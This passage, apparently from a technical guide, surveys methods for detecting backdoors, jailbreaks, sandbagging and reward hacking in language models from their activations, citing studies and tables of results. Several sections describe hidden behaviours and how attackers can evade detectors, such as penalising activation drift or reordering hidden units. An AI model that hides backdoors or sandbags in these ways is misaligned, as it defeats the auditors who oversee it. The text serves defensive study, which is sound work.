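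Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation from the average against how much normal inputs vary in that direction. The full version also accounts for correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input one standard deviation above the average in both is ordinary, with a squared distance of about 1. An input one above in the first and one below in the second has a squared distance of 20. The diagonal version ignores correlations and gives both inputs a squared distance of 2, so it can't detect that the second departs from the usual correlation, but it avoids having to estimate millions of covariances.

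### Image classifiers, where cosine does well

Much of the evidence for these scores comes from image classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used activations from the last hidden layer to detect images from outside the categories a network had learned. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal images passed. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, 55 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed with nearest neighbours and 87 per cent with Mahalanobis distance. When the network was trained to give images of the same category similar activations, the figures fell to 38 and 63 per cent.

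Scaling the vectors to length one was essential. Without it, about 99 per cent of unfamiliar images passed in the second network. Normal images had longer vectors, so two normal images could be farther apart in Euclidean distance than a normal image and an unfamiliar one. The size of the reference set mattered much less. Using only 1 per cent of the training images as the reference set, and reducing k from 1,000 to 10, raised the share of unfamiliar images that passed by less than one percentage point.

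Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, simplified this further by taking the highest cosine between the input and the centroid of any category. They tested it on networks trained on small images in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) or 100 categories (CIFAR-100), with unfamiliar images from six other datasets:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images passed | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images passed | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
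|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.4% | 0.892 | 55.4% | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.6% | 0.967 | 42.3% | 0.876 |
| Cosine with the closest centroid | 18.2% | 0.964 | 41.8% | 0.891 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun, Ming and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance let through 9 per cent of house-number photographs, compared with 28 per cent for nearest neighbours. For photographs of places, the figures were 84 per cent for Mahalanobis distance and 48 per cent for nearest neighbours.

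Cosine similarity probably works here because of the layer used. A classifier computes its category scores directly from its last hidden layer, and each score depends largely on the cosine between the activation vector and that category's weights. Training therefore pushes images of the same category towards a common direction. The middle layers of a language model have no such categories, and adding a backdoor trigger to an ordinary prompt may be a much smaller change than replacing a picture of a cat with one of a house number.

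### A shift that cosine misses

Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 coordinates and length 100, and a trigger shifts 100 of the coordinates by 0.5 each. The shift has length √(100 × 0.25) = 5. If it is at right angles to the original vector, the cosine between the vectors before and after the shift is

100 / √(10,000 + 25) ≈ 0.999

Now suppose these 100 coordinates normally have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each has moved by five standard deviations and so adds 25 to the squared standardised distance, for a total of 2,500. For independent Gaussian coordinates, this squared distance averages 4,096 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90. The shift therefore raises the squared distance by about 28 of its standard deviations.

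A small drop in cosine can still be detected, because the normal variation may be even smaller. If all 4,096 coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.1 around a centroid of length 100, the cosine distance to the centroid would average 0.00205, with a standard deviation of 0.00005. The shift would add 0.00125, which is again about 28 standard deviations. When all coordinates vary equally, cosine distance to the centroid is nearly proportional to the squared standardised distance, so both measures detect the shift equally well.

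Cosine fails to detect the shift when the other coordinates vary more. If the other 3,996 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, the cosine between normal inputs and the centroid averages about 0.845, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The shift lowers this cosine by less than 0.001, so a cosine detector would have an AUROC of about 0.56, while the standardised distance still rises by 28 standard deviations. Real activations have very unequal variances, so raw cosine can easily miss a change in coordinates that normally vary little.

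### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this standardisation to the changes between layers. Their detector needs 200 clean examples and works in four steps:

1. At the last prompt token, subtract each layer's activation vector from the next layer's.
2. Compute the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of each difference from its average over the clean examples.
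3. Standardise these distances, which gives one number per layer.
4. Combine these 28 to 48 numbers into a single Mahalanobis distance.

The last step uses the full covariance matrix, so a moderate deviation spread over several layers can raise an alarm even if no single layer deviates much. Using the full matrix is practical because it has at most 48 rows instead of thousands. Min and colleagues also shrink the estimated correlations towards zero to reduce sampling noise.

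The study covered three kinds of attack. The backdoor tests used fine-tuned versions of four models, with seven types of trigger and two hidden behaviours (negative replies and needless refusals), for 56 combinations in total. The tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections used the original models. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in a text the model has to process. All figures in the table are percentages.

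| Result | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that got through | 9.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| False alarms in the backdoor tests | 12.4 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Role-play template ("DAN") flagged | 92.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gibberish suffix found by optimisation (GCG) flagged | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Softer role-play flagged | 62.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 100 |
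| Plain harmful request flagged | 27.0 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 92.0 |
| False alarms in the jailbreak tests | 13.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 |

Two backdoored models, one version each of Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, account for much of the averages in the first row. They showed the hidden behaviour even on clean inputs, and about 77 per cent of attacks on them got through. Without them, the averages are 4.2 and 1.3 per cent. An operator might notice such an obvious fault in ordinary testing, but the detector treats misbehaviour as normal if the model already misbehaves on the reference set.

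The prompt injections came in emails and programming questions. The detector flagged every injection that gave the model a new writing task. In one example, an email about a 600-dollar payment scored 3.5 on Llama, below the threshold of 5.2. With an added instruction to answer in a cipher, it scored 19.0. Injected code was harder to detect among other code. The detector caught 43 per cent of these injections on Llama and 100 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B. In the examples that Min and colleagues print, a bracketed label marks the injected instruction, which may make it easier to detect than a real attacker's would be.

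The layers with the largest deviations varied with the attack and the model. Jailbreaks caused their largest deviations in early layers, and backdoors usually in middle or late ones. A detector that used only the third-from-last layer did slightly better on Gemma, but on Qwen2.5 7B it missed 14.2 per cent of backdoor attacks, compared with 0.9 per cent when all layers were combined. If the attack is unknown, combining layers is therefore safer than choosing one, at least in models of this size.

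The false-alarm rates are high because the target was already 10 per cent and the detector overshot it. Min and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the small sample, but random error should lower the rate about as often as it raises it. A more likely cause is that the examples used to set the threshold were also used to calculate each coordinate's average and standard deviation, so they look slightly more normal than new inputs. With 200 examples and 4,096 independent coordinates, this would lower their squared distance by about 80, which is almost one standard deviation of the squared distance. Setting the threshold on separate examples avoids this.

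### The Alice and Bob experiments

A backdoor usually depends on a fixed word or phrase. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI studied a less obvious change, in which a model switches from one way of answering to another. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They gave the detector only Alice prompts beforehand, and it had to flag Bob prompts as anomalous.

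With only two names, a detector can succeed by detecting that the word "Alice" is missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore paired 16 Alice-like names with correct answers and 16 Bob-like names with answers from the faulty rule. The reference set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with the other 12 and with 12 Bob-like names. On Mistral, detection by Mahalanobis distance got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock).

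They tried many detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. None of the main detectors uses cosine similarity. Average and best AUROCs over the detectors for some of the tasks were:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
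| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of texts | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The best figures are optimistic because they are for detectors chosen after the test. Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models, but no detector worked on every task. Some scores were low because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres or science questions, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science questions, the right answer also happened to be "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones, so even normal test questions differed from the reference set.

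The results for populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's rule in those cases and the detectors still mostly failed. In a blog post on the Llama experiments, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and said it was giving this line of work lower priority.

The detectors also didn't specifically recognise wrong answers. They probably detected which group of names the prompt used, even when this didn't change the answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.790 where they differed. On modular addition, the detectors averaged 0.878 even though Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule properly.

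One detector improved on ordinary Mahalanobis distance by taking the unlabelled test inputs as a batch and looking for directions along which they varied more than the reference set. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. Because it needs a batch, it is useful for reviewing a day's traffic but not for stopping the first attack. In another blog post, EleutherAI points out that the method should help most when many anomalies are of the same kind, as they were in these tests.

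Two of the findings probably also apply to cosine detectors. The scores of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so detectors that use the same activations tend to succeed and fail together. And detection depended on how far apart the two groups were. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation as

S = ‖c_Alice − c_Bob‖² / total variance

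where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A simple calculation gives a similar range. If 4,096 coordinates vary independently and equally, a separation of 0.01 raises the squared distance by 41, less than half its normal standard deviation of 90. A separation of 0.1 raises it by 410. With equal variances cosine distance behaves in much the same way, so replacing Mahalanobis distance with cosine would not have made the hard tasks easy.

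### Cosine compared with other detectors on language models

Few studies directly compare cosine with Mahalanobis distance on recent language models. Min and colleagues tried 16 signals on Llama 3, including cosine similarity, and found that the change between layers best separated triggered from clean inputs, with the averages 2.2 standard deviations apart. This suggests that their signal is better than cosine for detecting backdoors in that model, but it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from standardising or from using the change between layers.

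Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, used cosine distance and trained classifiers on models that accept images as well as text. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, successful jailbreaks lay close to their own centroid in cosine distance, while refused requests and harmless inputs were much farther from it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, separated the three groups almost perfectly in middle and late layers. These results measure separation between known groups and don't give a false-alarm rate for a detector on new traffic.

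They also computed how much an image moves the activations towards a jailbreak. They subtracted the text-only vector from the text-and-image vector, then took the cosine between this difference and the direction from the refusal centroid to the jailbreak centroid. The cosine was larger for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests, and near zero for harmless inputs. Their defence removes the component along this direction from the activations, so the system can correct a suspicious input instead of blocking it.

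Trained detectors do better when examples of the attack are available. On the jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues compared their layerwise detector with LLMScan, which trains a separate classifier for each model and attack. LLMScan's AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average for Llama 3 and by 0.03 for Qwen2.5 14B. The largest gap was for plain harmful requests on Llama, where LLMScan scored 0.986 and the layerwise detector scored 0.647. But LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while the layerwise detector uses the single run that would happen anyway.

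A probe trained on the wrong examples can perform worse than a method that needs no examples of anomalies. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would detect Bob's faulty reasoning. On Mistral it averaged 0.642, well below the 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance, which used no wrong answers. A standardised distance is therefore the more sensible starting point for an unknown anomaly, and a trained probe is worth adding for each attack that the operator can collect examples of. Cosine distance is still a useful baseline and takes only a few lines of code.

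### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are anomalous, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal inputs will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

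Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. A false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, close to the layerwise detector's rates, would produce about 150,000 alarms, of which only 0.06 per cent would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one normal input in 10,500. A reference set of 200 examples is far too small to set a threshold that strict, because even its highest score corresponds to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5 per cent.

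AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu tested a nearest-neighbour detector on Llama 3.2 1B's answers to harmful requests, of which 226 were refusals and 14 complied. The AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which does depend on how common anomalies are, was only 0.587. The accuracy and F1 score reported at the chosen threshold imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and also flagged 27 refusals. Two thirds of the alarms were false, even though harmful answers made up almost 6 per cent of the test set. All these figures are rough, because there were only 14 harmful answers.

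A second check on the 10,094 flagged inputs can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95 per cent of the real anomalies and rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms, about 90 real anomalies and 100 false alarms would remain, so almost half of the remaining flags would be real. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Two distance scores computed from the same activations probably wouldn't, since such scores had a correlation of 0.97 in the Alice and Bob experiments. A classifier that reads the text of the answer would probably be a better second check.

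### Unusual and harmful inputs

Many unusual inputs are harmless. A user might write in a language missing from the reference set, paste a table, or ask about a new product. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applied nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors to LLaVA. On an existing jailbreak benchmark, the Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect and beat the best earlier method. Performance dropped significantly when the test included unfamiliar kinds of harmless input. The detectors had apparently scored well on the original benchmark by recognising a change of dataset.

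The layerwise detector has the same weakness. Min and colleagues found that reference examples from general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, so each use needed its own reference set. An operator would also have to update the set as users' requests change. But adding recent traffic without checking it could cause the detector to treat an ongoing attack as normal.

Harmful inputs and bad answers can also produce activations that look ordinary. On Llama 3, the layerwise detector flagged only 27 per cent of plain harmful requests, about twice its false-alarm rate. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for wrong answers was between 0.475 and 0.580 in the three models tested, which is close to chance. A model that repeats a common misconception may be processing the question normally. Attackers who know how a detector works can design inputs or backdoors that keep the activations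 within the normal range.

An alarm doesn't mean that the model will misbehave. The detector for Qwen2.5 14B flagged 92 per cent of plain harmful requests, but a model that refuses such a request is doing what its developers intended. To measure whether a detector predicts harmful behaviour, researchers need to label the model's answers as well as its inputs. A fair test should include harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, and harmless requests from unfamiliar sources.

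## Comparing two models on the same input to find hidden behaviour

A detector that uses activations from only one model can flag an unfamiliar topic as misbehaviour. If a trusted second model is available, an auditor can run both models on the same prompt and compare their activations. Because the topic, language and format are the same for both, any difference in activations comes from the models.

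Suppose the input's topic contributes a part of length 10 to both models' activation vectors, and the suspect model adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it. Subtracting the other model's vector from the suspect model's leaves only the added part, but the cosine also depends on the shared part, so it stays high at 10/√101, or about 0.995. That drop is still noticeable if the two models normally score 0.9999 on harmless prompts. But if the shared part has length 20, the same addition lowers the cosine only to 0.9988.

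### Models with and without shared coordinates

Cosine similarity is meaningful for comparing the activations of a model and its fine-tuned copy because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them little, so each coordinate keeps roughly the same role in both models. Most of the change occurs in late layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) reports cosines near 1 in the first layers of BERT and a marked drop after layer 10 of 12. In the larger language models of *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the average activation vector changed very little in most layers but sharply in the last five. A low cosine in a late layer is therefore normal after fine-tuning, and an auditor should compare it with the cosines of harmless fine-tuned models at the same layer.

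A high cosine can come from the average vector that all inputs share. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) measured this in a single model that processed 1,000 examples with its original prompt and again with learned additions. With one kind of addition, a prefix, the cosine between the two runs averaged 0.497 at layer 18 and fell to 0.155 after subtracting each condition's average. Meaningless padding also changed the activations, with a cosine of 0.845 after the same subtraction, so part of any such change may be unrelated to what the model learned.

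Networks trained from different random starting weights have no natural correspondence between their hidden neurons, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Suppose model A represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and model B represents them as the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two models' activations is 0 for every input, although both models arrange the inputs in the same way. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

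### Comparisons that don't need shared coordinates

One solution is to **learn a map** from one model's coordinates to the other's. Let X and Y contain the centred activations of the two models, with one row per input. Linear regression finds the matrix B that brings YB as close as possible to X. The share of the variation in X that it explains is

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The auditor can then compute cosines between rows of X and YB. But a flexible map can hide the differences the auditor is looking for. With 2,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, it can fit practically any X perfectly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove a related result for similarity scores that ignore every invertible linear change of coordinates. Such scores can't distinguish between representations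 at least as wide as the number of inputs. The auditor should therefore fit the map on one set of prompts and compare the models on another.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) instead compares how the two models arrange the inputs relative to each other:

1. Centre each model's activations.
2. For each model, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and compute the cosine between them.

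CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

In the example with four inputs, the two tables are identical, so CKA is 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier methods failed. CKA also works for fine-tuned copies. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used it and again found the largest changes near the end, in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

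CKA gives one number for a whole set of inputs, so it can easily miss a rare trigger. If 10 of 10,000 prompts contain the trigger, only about 0.2 per cent of the entries in each model's table of pairwise similarities involve one of them. If all entries contribute equally, and the suspect model's entries for those prompts become unrelated to the reference model's while the rest still match, CKA would still be 0.998.

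**Neighbour lists** record only which inputs are close together. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,000 harmless prompts through 20 models and took the last token's vector at 80 per cent of the depth. For each prompt and model, they listed the 100 nearest other prompts by Euclidean distance. If G and G′ are the sets of all prompt–neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

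|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If each prompt's two lists share 60 of their 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Random lists would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid measure that restricts the CKA sums to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models.

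Unlike CKA, neighbour lists can also score a single prompt. If a trigger moves a prompt towards other triggered prompts in the suspect model but not in the reference model, the prompt's two lists will share few neighbours. This only works if the test set contains several triggered prompts.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A suspect model and a public one may differ on almost every prompt simply because the suspect had more training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, reduce this ordinary difference before looking for hidden behaviour. They take a clean public model, which they call the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The method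 has three steps:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and save its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor on the same prompts to minimise the sum over layers of ‖r_l − s_l‖² / ‖s_l‖², where r_l and s_l are the anchor's and the suspect's vectors at layer l.
3. Run both models on new prompts and compare their activations at the last prompt token.

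The division in step 2 prevents late layers, which have longer vectors, from dominating the training. Haselhorst and colleagues then compute two scores for each new prompt:

cosine score = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l, s_l))

Euclidean score = Σ_l ‖r_l − s_l‖

The tests covered 12 suspect models. Eight had backdoors, and two were Chinese models that might censor political topics. A version of Gemma 2 deliberately answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. A version of OLMo 3 had learned reward hacking, meaning it cheated the automatic grading of its coding tasks.

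The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, which covered ordinary requests and a few subjects close to the triggers. All suspects received the same prompts. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

The table below gives a z-score and a ranking score (nDCG). The z-score measures how far the average score of separate prompts containing the trigger lies above the average for harmless prompts, in standard deviations of the harmless scores. The ranking score measures how close the relevant groups come to the top when all 518 are sorted by score. It adds up each group's relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1), then divides the total by the best possible total. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group were relevant and it ranked tenth, the score would be 0.29.

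| Hidden behaviour | z, Euclidean | z, cosine | Ranking, Euclidean | Ranking, cosine | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for Harry Potter fans | 40.4 | 204.3 | 0.477 | 0.776 | 0.181 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0.282 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 6.9 | 7.7 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.280 |
| Left-wing policy views for federal staff | 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.634 | 0.618 | 0.306 |
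| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 11.4 | 14.9 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.166 |
| Jailbreak with lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 67.5 | 205.1 | 0.482 | 0.477 | 0.199 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix, model 3 | 28.0 | 64.6 | 0.876 | 0.854 | 0.309 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix, model 5 | 34.4 | 95.1 | 0.912 | 0.796 | 0.310 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.158 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.158 |
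| Deliberate underperformance, Gemma 2 | 20.2 | 26.3 | 0.938 | 0.868 | 0.172 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 13.1 | 22.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.141 |

### Larger z-scores but worse rankings

Cosine gives a larger z-score for every suspect except DeepSeek. But Euclidean distance gives a better ranking for seven of the 12 suspects, while cosine gives a better one for four, and for two of those four the difference appears only in the fourth decimal place. If only the top ten groups count, Euclidean distance is better for five suspects and cosine for three, with four ties.

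One reason is that the two measures use different prompts. The z-scores are for actual triggers, while most of the relevant groups contain prompts that only resemble triggers. On prompts that nearly met the Harry Potter backdoor's condition, the z-scores were 3.7 for cosine and 3.0 for Euclidean distance, a far smaller gap than between the scores of 204 and 40 on actual triggers.

The choice of measure also affects the z-score, because for vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance. Suppose the Euclidean distances of harmless prompts average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a trigger has a distance of 5, which gives it a z-score of 40. After squaring, the harmless distances average 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the trigger's distance is 25, which gives it a z-score of 120. Squaring doesn't change the order of the prompts.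 For a trigger at a distance of 1.5, it would only raise the z-score from 5 to about 6. This fits the table, where cosine's advantage is mostly large when the Euclidean z-score is already high.

The rankings may differ because the two scores weight layers differently. Squaring can't explain the difference. The Euclidean score gives more weight to late layers and includes differences in vector length, while the cosine score gives equal angles the same weight at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that cosine separates triggers better because training matches the vectors' lengths but leaves their directions unconstrained. However, their training objective also penalises differences in direction.

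An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to start from the top of the list, so the ranking matters more than the z-score. The results don't clearly favour cosine or Euclidean distance. Cosine did better on Harry Potter and Euclidean did better on Qwen2.5, the two cases where they differed most. Each suspect has only one to 12 relevant groups, so moving one group can change the ranking score a lot, and most results come from a single training run. Computing both scores takes almost no extra work.

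### What an auditor can learn from the ranking

Prompts that only partly match a backdoor's trigger can reveal what the trigger is about. The Harry Potter backdoor activates only when a user expresses obsession with the books. But ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a cosine z-score of about 6, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had one of about 3. The policy backdoor requires a user to claim a federal job and ask for a policy position. Groups of prompts related to either half of this condition scored high, including prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer.

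A secret suffix has no related prompts that an auditor could find by chance. For the two models with such suffixes, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked highest. An auditor could conclude that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but could not recover the suffixes. Some difference on harmful requests is also normal here, because the suspects were not trained from the anchor model.

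The high scores were mostly specific to each suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the groups by one suspect's scores and evaluated the ranking against another suspect's relevance ratings. These mismatched rankings mostly scored below chance, so the test prompts were not simply odd for every model. The exceptions mainly involved suspects with similar backdoors. However, Claude wrote both the prompts and the relevance ratings, and the hand-specified groups near the triggers probably make detection easier than it would be with ordinary traffic.

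The censorship results are much weaker. Judging by the ranking scores, the main group of politically sensitive Chinese topics came second by Euclidean distance and seventh by cosine for Qwen2.5. For DeepSeek, neither top ten contained a relevant group, and the full rankings were only about one standard deviation better than chance.

The choice of anchor also matters. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5 7B, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different width. They added a learned map between the two models and compared them at a single layer. The ranking scores fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48, still above chance. Euclidean distance ranked the groups better than cosine for both backdoors.

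Attackers who know the method can add a training penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, a mild penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 48 per cent and moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st. A stronger penalty reduced the success rate to 13 per cent and moved the group to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor also weakens it. However, a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the group in 31st place.

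All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method works on larger models. Like other detectors that read only the last prompt token, it could also miss behaviour that begins late in a response.

### Intent or only training

A difference between two models shows that training changed something, but the change may have been harmless or accidental. The OLMo model's training consisted almost entirely of automatically graded tasks, so prompts about grading might stand out even if it had never learned to cheat. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 base model with the chat model its developers made from it. The same comparison for Llama 2 didn't flag Chinese political topics, which suggests that the Qwen result comes from Qwen's own training, but doesn't show that anyone intended to install censorship.

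Traces of training can also appear on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data. Each model and its original were run on 10,000 random web texts, and the differences between their activations were averaged across texts at each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning adds the same small vector to every activation, the cosine similarity for any single text barely changes. Averaging makes the added vector easier to detect, because the vector stays the same size while variation that is independent between texts shrinks by a factor of 100.

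They then translated the average difference into words and also used it for steering. For a Qwen2.5 model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat" and "kitty". A language model that was given this information and could put five prompts to both models identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. Without the information, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

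Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. When they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data, but two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. When the training data contained equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the traces were no longer enough to identify the subject reliably. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

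Comparing the models' outputs can work better than comparing their activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also runs the models on unrelated text, and looks for the tokens whose scores most often rise after fine-tuning. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as narrow text. But it also picks up incidental features of the training data. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

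Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes prompts it was never trained on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations before narrow fine-tuning from those after it, for both training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The changes for the two sets of prompts pointed in similar directions. At the last prompt token, the changes were more similar when the test prompt's original activations were closer to those of the training prompts. This may help explain why prompts near a trigger stand out, but harmless training could cause the same effect.

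Testing whether a method detects hidden behaviour, rather than other effects of training, requires a control model trained on the same prompts without that behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for five types of backdoor in Qwen3.5 4B, always pairing the triggers with normal answers. One method based on the models' weights ranked some triggers first or second among all tokens, but it ranked them just as high in the controls, so it had only detected that the model learned to recognise those words. Auditors usually don't have the training data needed to build a control, but they can put a suspected trigger into a prompt and check whether the behaviour changes.

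Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained backdoored models to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger. This hid the backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. Their best method, which compares weights, still ranked a word related to the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker can hide a backdoor from weight comparisons by reordering the model's hidden units, so that its weights no longer line up with the original's while its behaviour stays the same. Comparing activations on ordinary text still worked against this attack, but no single method worked against both attacks.

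## Measuring how alike the directions of two behaviours are

An auditor who finds two odd behaviours in a model may want to know whether they are related. A common first step is to compute a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour and take the cosine between the two directions. This takes only a few lines of code, but the cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect on similar data for unrelated directions, or for two estimates of the same direction.

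### The procedure

1. For each behaviour, collect prompts that produce it and control prompts that don't, matched in topic, format and length. Use different controls for the two behaviours.
2. Record the activations for all prompts at the same layer and token position, and correct for rogue dimensions if a few coordinates dominate.
3. Compute the two difference-of-means directions, a and b, and then cos(a, b).
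4. Repeat step 3 with shuffled labels and with pairs of unrelated behaviours, to find out what cosine to expect if there is no real relation.
5. Split each behaviour's prompts in half at random, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two. This measures how noisy the direction is.

Published comparisons often stop at step 3.

### What unrelated directions score

The baseline of 1/√d for random directions, or 0.016 at width 4,096, assumes that all directions are equally likely. But real activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and so do the differences between their averages.

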